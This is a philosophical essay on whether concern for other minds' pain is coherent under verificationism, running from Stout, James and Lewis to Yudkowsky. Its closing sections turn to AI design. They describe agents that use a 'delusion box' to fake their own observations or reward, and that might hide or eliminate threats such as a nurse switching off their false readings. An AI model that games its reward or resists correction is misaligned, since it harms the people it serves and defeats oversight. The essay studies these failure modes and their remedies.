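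Usually, though, the two will act alike, and some simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose that a realist altruist divides the possible results into good signs (she relaxes, and goes on saying that her hand has stopped hurting) and bad signs. He thinks that there is a 5 per cent chance that she is in pain if the signs are good and a 95 per cent chance if they are bad. Treatment gives an 80 per cent chance of good signs, and doing nothing gives a 10 per cent chance. The probability that she ends up in pain is then:

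- with treatment, (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.95) = 0.23
- without treatment, (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0.95) = 0.86

A verificationist can score good signs at −5 and bad signs at −95 without mentioning pain. Treatment then has an expected score of −23 and doing nothing has −86, so he pays for the taxi too. The two men will agree on every choice of this kind, provided that a given set of signs is equally good evidence about her pain whichever act produced it. The face-freezing drug breaks this condition if her face is the only sign, so the verificationist has to count other signs too.

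But his scores of −5 and −95 came from the realist's opinion of how likely she was to be in pain. If he can't appeal to that opinion, he needs another reason to mind bad signs nineteen times as much as good ones. He might say that he just minds them, as most people mind screams. That motive is possible, and it need not be selfish, since someone can go without lunch to bring about a pattern of observations that gives him no pleasure. But the pattern is an odd thing to want for its own sake, and most people care about it because of what they think it shows about her.

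### The neighbour's headache

The British philosophers G. F. Stout and Bertrand Russell had pressed this point in 1907 and 1908 against the Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who called his philosophy humanism, and the American psychologist and philosopher William James. Schiller and James were pragmatists, who explained truth in terms of how well a belief works for the people who hold it.

In a review of Schiller, Stout wrote, "My sympathy with my neighbour's headache presupposes that he is actually feeling it." As Stout understood Schiller's theory, I postulate experiences other than mine, and the postulate is true if it helps me control my own experiences. But it could do that even if I were dreaming and nobody else felt anything. Russell took the pragmatists to hold that when we call it true that there are other people, we mean only that believing in them is useful. He said that learning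 the belief was useful would not relieve his loneliness, because what he wanted was "that other people should in fact exist".

Russell's version attacks the theory that a belief is true exactly when it is useful. On that theory, the usefulness of believing in other people would guarantee that they exist, which it plainly does not. Button doubts that James or Schiller held this theory. Schiller said that all truths work but refused to say that everything that works is true, and James, in his fullest treatment, gave only necessary conditions for truth. Button therefore restates the objection without mentioning truth. He says that, on the pragmatists' own view, "other minds exist" is only about my experiences, and that this is not enough.

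Put this way, the objection applies to any verificationist who restates altruism. Button illustrates it with a character called the locked-in-phenomenalist, who accepts the *Aufbau* construction as an account of what she means. He thinks this character is fair to Carnap but leaves the question open. She says that other people exist and have headaches, and she can give her reasons, but she also says that these claims reduce entirely to her own experiences. Someone who sympathises with a neighbour wants their sympathy to be about the neighbour's own headache, and the phenomenalist has told us that she is not talking about anything of that kind.

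According to James, Stout also drew the harsher conclusion that a pragmatist's interest in other people would become a veiled form of self-interest. This does not follow. If a verificationist can't even mention his neighbour's headache, he may fail to want anything for his neighbour, but he need not want anything for himself either.

### Schiller's replies

Schiller took Stout to be accusing him of solipsism and gave two answers. The first, a "pragmatic rebuttal", was that a humanist may try out solipsism as a hypothesis but will almost certainly drop it because it fits so badly with his experience. Schiller added that everyone else rejects solipsism on the same grounds but is less frank about it.

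Schiller may well be right about why people reject solipsism. But Button points out that the complaint was about what Schiller would mean by saying that other minds exist, not whether he would say it. The locked-in-phenomenalist could give Schiller's rebuttal word for word, since her experiences also lead her to say that there are other people.

In his second answer, Schiller distinguished two ways of postulating other minds. I can postulate that my experiences behave *as if* there were minds behind them, which he thought was compatible with solipsism. Or I can postulate that other minds *exist*, and he said that if this postulate works, its success seems to prove that they really do. Schiller claimed to postulate other minds in the second way.

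This at least bears on what "other minds exist" means, but Button argues that Schiller cannot maintain the distinction. A straight stick half under water looks as if it is bent, and the "as if" makes sense because we can pull the stick out or run a hand along it. A solipsist who says that it is as if there were other minds has no such test in mind, because she means that everything will go on that way however closely anyone looks. Schiller held that if it is as if something were so for all intents and purposes, then it *is* so, and that anyone who still calls it a fiction is wrongly assuming that truth copies reality. So he could not allow that other minds might seem to exist in every respect and yet not exist. But someone who hopes that his neighbour's headache is more than a useful postulate is worried about exactly that possibility.

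Other remarks of Schiller's support Button's reading. He described the world as "built up out of nothing else than experience", and eventually concluded that this experience was his own. He also said that persons, like things, seem to be man-made, in the sense that human interests single them out. When James remarked that the truth of "Caesar exists" depends on Caesar's existence, Schiller wrote to him that he could not see how Caesar's death could ever transcend the evidence for it. He probably could not have made sense of a fact about someone else's headache that went beyond the evidence either.

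### James's replies

James, in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), told Russell that he had confused what a belief is about with what makes it true. Calling a speech eloquent means that it affects its audience in certain ways, not that it is about eloquence. Likewise, a belief in other people is about other people, even if its truth consists in how it works. "Other men exist" and "it is expedient to believe that other men exist" are different propositions, and someone can believe either without the other.

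Button finds this only partly successful. It works when I discuss someone else's belief. "It is useful for Sigi to believe in other minds" clearly says something different from "other minds exist", because it is about Sigi. But it fails when I say that it is useful for *me* to believe in other minds. James had explained the difference by saying that the person who describes a belief's workings is not the believer, and here they are the same person.

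James could have made a better argument here. A nervous tennis player may find it useful to believe that her serve is excellent while knowing that it is mediocre, so "it is useful for me to believe my serve is excellent" and "my serve is excellent" differ in content, even though both are about herself. This answers Russell's original charge, but it does not help a verificationist. The tennis player can check her serve independently of whether her belief is useful, whereas the verificationist's theory of meaning allows no similar difference between someone next door having a headache and there being every possible sign of one.

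James replies to Stout in an earlier chapter of *The Meaning of Truth*. He says that people find it satisfying to believe that the other man's feeling really exists. If disbelief makes the world cold and heartless, as Stout says, then a pragmatist has every reason not to disbelieve. Taken alone, this is little better than Schiller's rebuttal, because it explains only why a pragmatist would go on believing in the headache. But James adds that satisfaction is never sufficient for truth. If the reality a belief is about did not exist, he would call the belief false, however satisfying it was. He calls himself an "epistemological realist" and concedes that pragmatism in Schiller's humanistic form is compatible with solipsism.

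Button also quotes William James's reply to the philosopher James Pratt, who had objected that no chain of experiences can lead from my thought to your headache, because my experiences end where yours begin. James granted that the headache "transcends" him, and he treated its reality as a question of natural fact. Button concludes that James escapes the objection because he is a realist about other minds, but that Schiller does not. James would have disliked this conclusion, since he insisted that his doctrine and Schiller's were identical. Button thinks James was too charitable about his friend's chances of constructing a world with other people in it.

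If Button is right, someone who accepts premise 2 cannot use James's escape. James can say that sympathy reaches the neighbour's headache because he allows claims about things he could not experience himself.

### The automatic sweetheart

James once argued that "God" and "matter" mean the same thing if choosing one over the other makes no difference to our future experience. Button applies the same test to people. A world in which others have headaches and a world in which only I feel anything would seem exactly the same to me, so by that test the two hypotheses would also mean the same thing.

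James himself says, in a footnote to *The Meaning of Truth*, that he noticed the flaw in his argument as soon as he had given it in a lecture. He had thought of an "automatic sweetheart", a body with no soul that nobody could tell apart from a living woman. She laughs, talks, blushes and nurses her lover as tactfully as if she had a soul. James says that certainly nobody would regard her as a full equivalent of a living woman, because we crave sympathy, love and recognition, and we value how people treat us mainly as an expression of what we believe they feel. He concludes that belief in the automatic sweetheart "would not work".

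That phrase allows two readings. James may mean only that a man who thought his sweetheart was an automaton would be miserable. In that case, an automaton would suit him just as well if he never doubted that she had a mind. Schiller could have accepted this. Button takes James to mean that the lover wants her to have a mind, and quotes a letter to Schiller in which James says that we want her caresses to be "meant and felt". Button's reading also explains why the man would be miserable. The sweetheart treats him the same way whether or not she has a mind, so the thought that she is an automaton can upset him only if he already wanted something from her besides that treatment.

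James's lover wants something for himself, as James admits by attributing the craving to our egoism. To make the case about altruism, suppose that the lover and his sweetheart both seem to have toothache, and only one dose of painkiller is left. A generous man will give it to her if she is a woman, but if she is an automaton, only he is in pain, and he may as well take it himself.

A verificationist has a good answer to this. He can agree that the thought of the automaton is chilling, and point out that the chill is itself an experience, which his theory can accommodate. Carnap would explain the chill by saying that we imagine a feeling whenever we describe someone as loving, and that the story requires us to stop imagining it. The verificationist can add that the thought has no bearing on what to do. Nobody could tell the automaton from a woman, so no lover will ever discover that he has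 one or have a reason to keep the painkiller. James himself says that no one takes the hypothesis seriously.

This answer explains how a verificationist can live as an altruist does. He can pay for the taxi, refuse the face-freezing drug and hand over the last dose, and his preference is coherent. But it isn't altruistic in the ordinary sense, because he cares about a pattern of possible observations rather than how things go for her. Appealing to the loss the lover feels doesn't make it altruistic. If the chill were what mattered, a pill that stopped him from ever feeling it would be as good as a sweetheart who loved him. He might take the pill for his own comfort, but he wouldn't suppose that it had given her any feelings.

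The claim that no difference in action follows is also true only if everyone dismisses the automaton hypothesis. Suppose a man comes to believe, without any new evidence, that his sweetheart feels nothing. He expects her to wince and complain exactly as before, yet he takes the painkiller himself. A verificationist can say that he has stopped minding her winces, and that would predict what he does. But the man would say he took it because she has no toothache.

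## Other minds as meaningful but unverifiable

Realists say the man in the café wants exactly what he thinks he wants, which is for the woman's hand to stop hurting. Most of them deny premise 2, the claim that a statement about what exists is meaningful only if it constrains what someone can expect to experience. They then have to explain how words can be about something the speaker can never check. Some appeal to what we can imagine and others to the causes of what we observe, and the two explanations have different implications for some kinds of pain.

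### Two senses of "verifiable"

In *Experience and Meaning* (1934), the pragmatist C. I. Lewis agreed with the verificationists that people who make a claim should be able to say what experience would confirm it. But he warned that this requirement can become absurd. I can verify something only in my own experience, at the moment of verifying. If I can mean only what I can verify in that way, I can mean only what is in my experience now, so "yesterday" could refer only to a present memory and "tomorrow" only to a present expectation.

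Lewis used the wall behind his back as a counterexample. When he thinks of the wall, he has memories, images and expectations in mind. If he turned round and saw it, that would be a different kind of experience. A thought only about the memories and images could never be mistaken, so it could not be knowledge. So even an ordinary thought has to be about something beyond the experience of having it.

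He then compared three claims, each much harder to check than the last but no less meaningful. He need only reach out to check that his watch is on the table. In 1934 nobody had seen the far side of the moon or knew how to get there, but anyone could say roughly what a traveller would find, such as mountains or a plain. An electron is too small to see with any microscope, but according to Lewis, people who picture it as a tiny bullet still make sense, provided that they would recognise some possible observation as confirming the picture.

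Lewis concluded that "verifiable" has two senses. A claim may be verifiable because we would recognise an experience that confirmed it, or because we could actually reach such an experience, step by step, from where we are. He held that a claim needs only the first kind of verifiability to be meaningful. The second matters for knowledge, which needs some assurance of truth. For example, if someone burns a sealed letter unread, nobody may ever know whether it contained a proposal of marriage, but we know what reading one would have been like.

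Premise 2 ties meaning to what someone can expect, and people can expect only experiences that somebody might have. Lewis would say that Premise 2 rests on confusing a condition for knowing with a condition for meaning.

### The robot's toothache

Lewis says that a robot could have a toothache in the sense of having a swollen jaw and behaving accordingly, but it would feel no pain. The solipsist asks whether other people are like that robot. Verificationists call the question meaningless unless "your pain" stands for something observable, such as your behaviour. Lewis replies that identifying the pain with the behaviour assumes the answer, because the solipsist is asking whether there is any pain in addition to the behaviour.

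He did not claim that he could find out whether you were an automaton. Any pain he felt would be his own, so it could not show him that you had experiences of your own. But he could imagine your pain, as distinct from everything he observed of you, just as he could imagine a toothache he might have tomorrow. He therefore knew what would make it true or false that you were an automaton, and he called this "a question of fact". On this account, the man in the café knows what he wants to end because he knows what it is for a hand to hurt, and the face-freezing drug would not end that pain.

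In discussing the electron, Lewis says that we cannot rule out a hypothesis unless we can say categorically that the conditions for verifying it could never arise. But he also says that he could never, in the nature of the case, verify another person's pain. A critic might conclude that by Lewis's own standard we can rule out other minds.

Lewis's best answer is that someone else can do the verifying. He says a claim's meaning doesn't depend on whether the verifying experience is mine, yours or nobody's. If the woman's hand hurts, her own experience verifies the claim that it does. Lewis is only describing what would make the claim true, which answers a critic who complains that he is assuming she has a mind. Similarly, we cannot describe what would verify that there is a unicorn in the garden without mentioning a unicorn, and nobody thinks this makes the claim circular.

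Lewis also considered the hypothesis that the stars would continue in their courses if all minds disappeared from the universe. Nobody could check this, because any witness would be a mind. But we can imagine what someone would see if, contrary to the hypothesis, someone were there. He thought we can also talk meaningfully about numbers no one will ever count and inventions no one has ever thought of.

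The stars are easier to imagine than the woman's pain, because adding an imaginary spectator would not change them. If I imagine myself as a spectator of her pain, I either see only her face or feel a pain that is mine. I have to imagine that *she* is in pain, and it is not obvious that I can do this by imagining a pain.

### Wittgenstein's objection

Wittgenstein raised this difficulty in section 302 of his posthumous *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He says it is not easy to imagine someone else's pain on the model of our own, because we have to imagine a pain we do not feel on the model of one we do. If I imagine a pain moving from my hand to my arm, or even feeling a pain in another person's hand, I am still imagining my own pain.

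In section 350 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares saying that another person has the same pain as I do to saying that it is five o'clock on the sun. He argues that "she has the same as I have" explains nothing until we know what counts as the same in her case. Otherwise we could explain a stove's pain in the same way. If the stove and I are both in pain, then the stove has what I have, but we still don't know what it would mean for a stove to be in pain.

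Lewis thought that nothing could have clearer content than the supposition of "a consciousness like mine connected with a body like my own". Wittgenstein asks what "like mine" means when no one can compare the two. Lewis may have exactly the same mental image when he imagines your toothache as when he imagines his own, so something other than the image must make the first thought a thought about you.

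None of this implies that other people feel nothing, or that it is nonsense to say they are in pain. Wittgenstein thought that the word "pain" gets its meaning from its place in our lives, where people cry out and others comfort them and ask where it hurts. If he is right, the altruist's wish still makes sense, but Lewis has not explained why. Lewis's robot example is more vulnerable, because Wittgenstein doubted that we can make much sense of the idea that everyone around us is an automaton.

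A realist can reply that we know why it makes no sense to say that it is five o'clock on the sun. The time of day at a place depends on where the sun stands in the sky there, and the sun has no position in its own sky. It is much harder to say what is missing when I attribute pain to someone else. A sensation is a pain because it hurts, and hurting does not seem to include being *mine*. So I can imagine a pain and suppose that it is another person's, even if nothing in what I imagine shows whose it is. Similarly, I can picture a cottage and suppose that it belongs to my uncle, although nothing in the picture shows who owns it.

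This answers the comparison with the sun better than it answers section 302. I can explain what it is for my uncle to own a cottage by saying that he bought it and can sell it. If Wittgenstein asks what it is for the pain to be hers, the realist can say that she is the one who feels it, but may have nothing more basic to offer. Some explanations have to stop somewhere, and this is not an obviously bad place to stop, but it won't help a critic who finds "she feels it" obscure.

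### Schlick's answer to solipsism

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, replied to Lewis in 1936 in *Meaning and verification*. He holds that the meaning of a statement is the method of its verification, but he accepts Lewis's distinction and sharpens it. For him, something is *empirically* possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature. We learn what is empirically possible from experience, and we are often unsure. Schlick is certain he can lift a book, thinks he can lift a table, and doubts he can lift a billiard table. Something is *logically* possible if we can describe it without breaking the rules for using our words. "The campanile is 100 feet and 150 feet high" breaks those rules, whereas "Rivers flow uphill" is false but describes something logically possible.

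According to Schlick, a statement is meaningful if verifying it is logically possible, so people could talk sensibly about the far side of the moon even if the laws of nature ruled out any journey there. He and Lewis agree that we can meaningfully ask whether we survive death. Schlick says we could verify the answer by waiting until we die, and that he can easily imagine watching the funeral of his own body.

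The test proposed by Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, is far less strict than premise 2. Premise 2 implies that it is meaningless to say a tree fell in a forest that nobody ever visits, but the claim passes Schlick's test because we can easily describe a visit. So anyone who argues that altruism is incoherent because its object is unverifiable is using a stricter test than Schlick's.

Unlike Lewis, Schlick did not want meaning to depend on mental pictures. He could talk about the sound of a friend's voice even when he could not call it to mind. He also thought it made sense to talk about creatures whose perceptions are entirely different from ours, so long as we can say what observations would lead us to assert that they exist. On this view, a man who has never been able to feel pain can still talk about other people's pain and want it to stop, even though he may be unable to imagine what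 their burns feel like.

Lewis and Schlick disagreed about solipsism. Lewis held that all given experience is first-person, and he used "egocentric predicament" for the difficulty that each of us is confined to our own experience. Schlick denied that this predicament exists. He thought that experience in its most basic form is neutral and that immediate data "have no owner", a phrase he took from Wittgenstein. He accepted that I have a special place in my experience, but he thought that I learn this from experience. In his view, idealists had mistaken it for a necessary truth.

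The sentence "I can feel only my own pain" may mean that I feel pain when this body touches a hot kettle and not when another body does. That is true, but we can describe a world in which it is false, where I feel a sting whenever the woman at the next table burns herself. If the solipsist replies that the sting would still be mine because I felt it, he makes the sentence true by definition, and we cannot learn from it whether anyone else feels pain.

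This is a good answer to one argument for solipsism, but it does not tell us whether the woman feels anything. It is also unclear how Schlick can say that a pain is hers if experience has no owner. He could connect the pain with her body, as Carnap did in his construction, but that would not answer the realist's question of whether the pain is really there.

Still, Schlick concedes a lot to the realist. If nothing about a pain itself makes it mine, then the word "pain" can also apply to pains I don't feel. "Her hand hurts and I feel nothing" breaks no rule of English, so it seems to describe a logical possibility. But Schlick would have to say who could verify it. If the woman could, he and Lewis hardly disagree about what her pain is. If only I could, he faces the egocentric predicament, which he says does not exist.

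### Believing in what nobody will observe

A claim can be meaningful without being worth believing. The claim that there are invisible fairies at the bottom of the garden is meaningful, but an altruist should not spend money on their welfare. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to explain why believing in some things we can never observe does not commit us to believing in every invisible thing anyone suggests.

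He imagines sending a photon towards one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies, where it is unlikely to hit anything. The photon travels at the speed of light, so he cannot catch it. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to affect him, even indirectly. He thinks it would be silly to believe that the photon vanishes at that moment, because this would violate the conservation of energy and the photon's existence would somehow have to depend on whether he could still detect it.

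We have reason to believe that the photon continues because the laws of physics, for which we have a great deal of evidence, imply that it does. If I am certain I sent the photon and 99 per cent confident in laws which imply that it will continue, I should be at least 99 per cent confident that it will, even without separate evidence from beyond the horizon. Yudkowsky calls this belief in the *implied* invisible. If I believed for no reason that the photon had hit a speck of dust, I would be believing in an *additional* invisible. He says that we should leave the probability of such extra claims unchanged, and he doubts that they are usually worth tracking.

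This matters to altruists because victims are easy to invent. Yudkowsky gives the example of demons who will torture an enormous number of people, somewhere you can never check, if you say the word "Niblick". Someone who cares about people they cannot observe might seem to have a reason never to say it. Yudkowsky admits that his principle can fail in theory in exotic cases like this one, though he could not think of a case where it fails in practice.

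In *This Territory Does Not Exist*, ike replied that Yudkowsky had already adopted an additional belief by taking the equations to describe the universe and not just his expectations. ike's map contains the photon even after the photon can no longer affect any prediction, but he asks why he should care, since he uses the map only to make predictions.

If we take the laws of physics to describe the world, Yudkowsky is right about what they imply, and anyone who claims that the photon stops existing at the horizon has to add a law to that effect. But ike takes the laws to describe only his own expectations, so the photon example gives him no new reason to change his mind.

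The argument also needs an extra step to reach another person's pain, because the laws of physics describe energy and particles but not pain. To infer that the woman's hand hurts, the man needs a general law connecting burned hands and working nervous systems with pain, and he has felt such a connection only in himself. If he accepts the general law, her pain is an implied invisible. He could avoid this conclusion only by exempting every body except his own from the law. This reasoning is close to Hyslop and Jackson's defence of the argument from analogy, and a determined sceptic can resist it in the same way.

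### The colony ship

At the end of *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky gives an altruist a reason to care about the photon. He imagines that you are about to launch a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster. By the time the passengers arrive and set up a colony, the universe will have expanded too much for them ever to send a message back. You have to decide whether to make the "purely altruistic effort" of founding the colony for the sake of the people who would live happily there. The effort is pointless if you think the ship stops existing on the way. He adds that someone might one day have to make this decision in real life.

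The choice is real even though the launcher will never learn the outcome. Suppose the launcher can choose between two ships. Both behave identically until they cross the horizon, but engineers have found a fault in one that will kill everyone aboard a year after arrival. No news of the deaths can reach Earth. Most people would choose the safe ship, even at some extra cost, and would give the passengers' lives as their reason.

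One commenter asked whether a passenger on the ship should worry that the Earth will stop existing during the voyage. From the passengers' side, we are the ones who pass out of reach, and we would presumably think it odd if they concluded that it no longer made sense to wish us well.

Another commenter suggested a case in which the victim is unobservable without being far away. A machine tortures someone inside a black box for fifty years and then destroys every trace of what happened. The commenter could not interact with the victim any more than with the departed photon, but he still thought the torture was bad.

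ike agrees that distance makes no difference. In *This Territory Does Not Exist*, he says that the question about the ship applies "just as much to a local altruistic act", so if helping a neighbour turns out to be unproblematic, launching the ship will be too.

He is right that both cases depend on whether we can meaningfully talk about experiences that are not our own, but this can support the realist just as well. Someone who is sure that it makes sense to want a neighbour's headache to stop has no reason to change their mind when the neighbour boards a ship.

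Verificationists who want to keep some form of altruism can also restate their concern for the neighbour in terms of the signs he gives of how he feels, but the colonists will eventually give the launcher no signs. If he counts only what he can expect to observe after the launch, the sound ship and the faulty one are equally good, and he should take whichever is cheaper. If he counts what he *would* have observed had he gone along, he can still prefer the sound ship. But then he is relying on observations he could have made only by living a different life, which is much closer to what Lewis and Schlick allow than to premise 2.

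### A place in the network of causes

In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky (2012) later proposed a rule to replace the verificationist's. He wanted it to exclude meaningless statements without excluding any that might be true, so it could not require a statement to make a difference to anyone's experience. For example, nobody will ever be able to test the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake, but Yudkowsky thinks the claim is plainly meaningful and false.

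His rule is that a statement can be true or false of our universe only if it is about something we can find by following causes and effects, in either direction, from ourselves. Someone on Earth who saw the shipyard can go back from that sight to the shipyard, then forward to the ship and its journey over the horizon. He can take the last step because he has seen in other cases that objects do not vanish. But if literary critics connect the labels "post-utopian" and "colonial alienation" only with each other, following causes will never lead us to what the labels are supposed to describe.

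The rule works well for the man in the café if pain causes behaviour. He hears the woman cry out and traces the cry back to its cause. The rule also works for a patient too paralysed to cry out, because we can trace an injury forward to its usual effects in the nervous system. And it gives the realist another reply to Wittgenstein. "She has the same as I have" can mean that her cry comes from the same kind of state that makes me cry out. We may not know whether it does, but we have said what is supposed to be the same without having to imagine feeling her pain.

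This reply has the same gap as the argument from best explanation, since an automaton would also have some inner state that made it cry out. The realist has to add that the state must be like mine in whatever respect makes mine hurt, and must explain what that respect is. This is harder for someone who thinks the hurting is something beyond any process in the brain than for someone who thinks pain is such a process and can name it.

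The difficulty is greatest for epiphenomenalists, who hold that experiences have physical causes but no physical effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their main reason is that every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. On their view, the burn causes both the woman's cry and her pain, but the pain does not cause the cry. *The Fabric of Real Things* leaves readers to decide whether the rule makes this view meaningless. The view might seem meaningful, because we can follow causes forward from the burn to the pain, just as we followed them from the shipyard to the ship.

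Yudkowsky (2012), in *Causal Reference*, says that the two cases differ. We have observed ships and the persistence of objects, so our observations settle which ship we mean and what happens to it. But nothing that anyone has observed, said or written could depend on an experience that has no effects. As an illustration, he imagines that our universe is a computer simulation whose programmer has added two hidden variables. Whenever Yudkowsky sneezes, one switches to its first value and the other to its second, and neither affects anything else. Suppose he thinks, "There is a variable that turns to 1 when I sneeze." Nothing determines which of the two variables he is thinking about, or which of its values he means by "1", even though the thought seems clear to him.

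Lewis thought that being able to imagine another person's pain was enough to make statements about it meaningful. Yudkowsky says that when we imagine something, we learn mainly what human brains can imagine. He can imagine civilisations of conscious beings living on the hairs in his nose. They feel everything that happens there, including the sneezes that wreck their world, but can never affect any of it. On Lewis's account, the claim that these beings exist is meaningful, and an altruist ignores it only because he has no reason to believe it. Yudkowsky asks how we could even talk about such beings.

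If pain has no effects, Yudkowsky's argument applies to our own pain as well as other people's. We would say "my hand hurts" whether or not anything hurt, so he concludes that the words would be gibberish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for beliefs. Epiphenomenalists must say either that pains do not cause people to believe they are in pain, or that those beliefs also have no physical effects. Epiphenomenalists can answer that we know our own pain by having it, not through anything it causes. That might explain how a man knows he has a toothache, but not how the toothache helps cause him to tell the dentist about it.

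An altruist does not have to settle this dispute to know what he wants. If the woman's pain helps to cause her cry, he can talk about it under both Lewis's account and the causal rule. If her pain causes nothing, he can talk about it only under Lewis's account, and it played no part in the man's paying for the taxi. He could still end her pain by treating the burn, which would remove its cause.

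## Designing an altruistic agent without deciding what is real

One commenter on *This Territory Does Not Exist* told ike that altruism is a value, not a belief, and asked whether he really thought nobody could configure a mind to be altruistic, even in principle. If altruism is a value, the altruist doesn't have to show that it is true, just as a gardener doesn't need evidence that her fondness for roses is true.

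ike agreed that altruism is a preference, but he called it an incoherent one and fell back on premise 5, that nobody can configure a mind to pursue an incoherent goal. The reply granted that altruism seems incoherent if the existence of other minds is. Anyone who accepts this concession has to refute verificationism before starting work on the machine.

The concession may go too far. Engineers make a machine pursue a goal by writing down how it should score outcomes, and they may be able to write down an altruist's scores without saying what exists.

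### A goal as a function on a world-model

Suppose two engineers, a realist and an instrumentalist, are designing a robot to look after a hospital patient. The robot needs a world-model to predict what will happen if it gives an injection. Both engineers include a variable for the patient's pain, because this one variable helps predict whether she will cry out when moved, sleep through the night and ask for morphine. The instrumentalist doesn't object to the variable, because it is useful. Nor should ike, since he accepts a photon in his own map long after it has stopped mattering to his predictions.

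The engineers now need to give the robot a utility function. Let *o* stand for everything the robot observes, *a* for everything it does, and *z* for one possible history of the hidden variables. An observation-based goal is a function *u*(*o*), and a world-directed goal is a function *u*(*z*). Either may also subtract the cost of the robot's actions. The robot cannot look up *z*, so it uses its world-model to work out how probable each *z* is, given what it has done and observed, and takes the average:

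U(*a*, *o*) = the sum, over every *z*, of P(*z* given *a* and *o*) × *u*(*z*)

Both engineers can write this formula. The realist thinks *z* describes the patient and the instrumentalist thinks it is a bookkeeping device, but no line of the program depends on who is right, so their robots will behave identically. ike says that he could not coherently want the "true map" to have an XML tag (a label in a data file) that reads "this really exists". The program contains no such tag, so his objection gives him no reason to change it.

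Once the robot has taken the average, U depends only on what the robot does and observes. U therefore ranks courses of action and experience, which a verificationist can hardly call meaningless. The goal is still not observation-based, because the same observations can receive different scores depending on what the robot did. When the patient is lying quietly, the score is high if the robot has given her a painkiller and low if it has given her a drug that only stops her from showing pain.

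### Treatment or masking

Suppose the patient is in pain and the robot has three options. Treatment carries a penalty of 2 points and has a 0.9 chance of ending both the pain and its signs. Masking has no penalty of its own and permanently removes the signs, but it leaves the pain. Doing nothing leaves both. The observation-based goal subtracts 10 points if the signs remain, and the world-directed goal subtracts 10 points if the pain remains.

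Under either goal, treatment has an expected score of −2 − (0.1 × 10) = −3. The goals disagree about masking:

| | Observation-based goal | World-directed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | −3 | −3 |
| Masking | 0 | −10 |
| Doing nothing | −10 | −10 |

The observation-based robot masks the pain, and would still do so if masking carried any penalty below 3. The world-directed robot treats the patient and ranks masking no higher than doing nothing. In a ward with no masking drug, both robots would treat her.

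A careful verificationist also counts the observations someone could make, and a robot that did the same might reject masking too. But the robot would need its world-model to predict those observations, so its goal would no longer depend only on what it observes.

Another commenter on ike's post raised a similar problem. An agent that tries to minimise the errors it observes can succeed by biasing its observations. The commenter thought it useful to have a concept of such biases, as when a thermometer reads 22 degrees but the temperature is really 24. ike answered that we can describe the bias by comparing the thermometer with others. If every thermometer ever made had read one degree low, he said, we would just have a different scale.

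ike is right that an agent can manage without a concept of reality here. What it does need is a model in which the temperature and the reading are separate variables, so that holding a match under the thermometer changes the reading without warming the room. The hospital robot likewise needs one variable for pain and another for its signs. An instrumentalist can supply both.

### Agents that can falsify their own observations

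Masking is a special case of a problem that Ring and Orseau described in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box", a device between an agent and its surroundings that can replace any observation with another. The agent programs the box as part of each action. At first the box lets everything through unchanged, and they ask which agents will leave it that way.

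A reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. It tries to maximise a reward that it receives as part of its observations, and it can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose that it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, and let *p* be its credence that the box exists. Per step, using the box is worth at least *p*, and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*). Using the box is therefore better once *p* exceeds two-thirds, and the agent can raise *p* by exploring.

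Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent will also use the box. One whose goal is defined by its observations will feed itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. One that tries to predict its observations will make the box produce something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from observations it has made up. Not all of these arguments are full proofs.

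The knowledge-seeking agent shows that resisting delusion does not make an agent an altruist. It would study the patient closely but have no reason to relieve her pain unless it learned something by doing so. An agent that does delude itself may be dangerous. If the environment can alter its code, an agent whose goal is defined by its observations may look for somewhere safe to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats. A nurse who came to switch off the robot's false readings could count as a threat.

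In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) looked for a remedy by examining his own motives. He cares about his dogs' happiness. He couldn't see or hear them as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because they were quiet. From this model of the dogs, he judged that they were reasonably happy. He proposed that an artificial agent should likewise learn a world-model first and then compute its utility from the states of that model, using a version of the formula above.

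One of his examples amounts to three switches, each on or off, with the second hidden from the agent. At every step, the second switch takes the first's previous position, and the third takes the second's previous position. The first switch's new position depends on the other two, with a 1 per cent chance of being the opposite. The agent sees the first and third switches and scores 1 whenever it guesses the second correctly. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it sees with whatever it likes.

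The agent has to discover that a second switch exists. It usually sees a sequence that repeats every seven steps, and two switches have only four combinations, so two switches alone cannot explain it. Hibbard wrote a program to try 1,458 simple sets of rules and found only one, in two equivalent forms, that produced the right sequence.

Once the agent has learned the rules, it has a reason to leave the box alone. Having just seen the first switch, it knows where the second will be at the next step. If it uses the box, it has to calculate from old information, and the occasional random changes will eventually reduce its guesses to chance. In another example, where the agent has to predict a switch it can see, it scores an average of 0.875 per step if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it deludes itself.

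Hibbard offers these as two examples and does not claim a general proof. They also differ from the altruist's case in an important way, because Hibbard's agent can only guess the position of the hidden switch, whereas the hospital robot can change how much pain the patient is in. His agent rejects false observations because they would make its guesses less accurate, and the robot rejects masking because it would leave the patient in pain. If the robot were certain that it had cured her for good, covering its cameras would not lower its score.

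### Whether the agent cares only about its model

The robot computes its score from a pain variable in its model, so it could get a perfect score by setting that variable to zero or deleting it, even while the patient was still groaning. If the robot would be satisfied with that result, it never cared about the patient.

But the robot decides whether to make this edit using its current model. That model predicts that a robot without the pain variable will see no reason to treat her, so she will go on hurting. The edit therefore scores −10. Keeping the variable and treating her scores −3, so the robot keeps it. The edit would score 0 only if the robot judged it by the model it would have afterwards, and the engineers must avoid building it that way. A mother whose son is missing might refuse a pill that would convince her he was safe, for much the same reason. She knows the pill would make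 her happy, but she also knows she would stop looking for him.

The robot has to use its model to compare outcomes, but that doesn't make the model the thing it is trying to improve. Similarly, a man who chooses a holiday destination by studying a map relies on his idea of the place, but he wants to visit the place itself.

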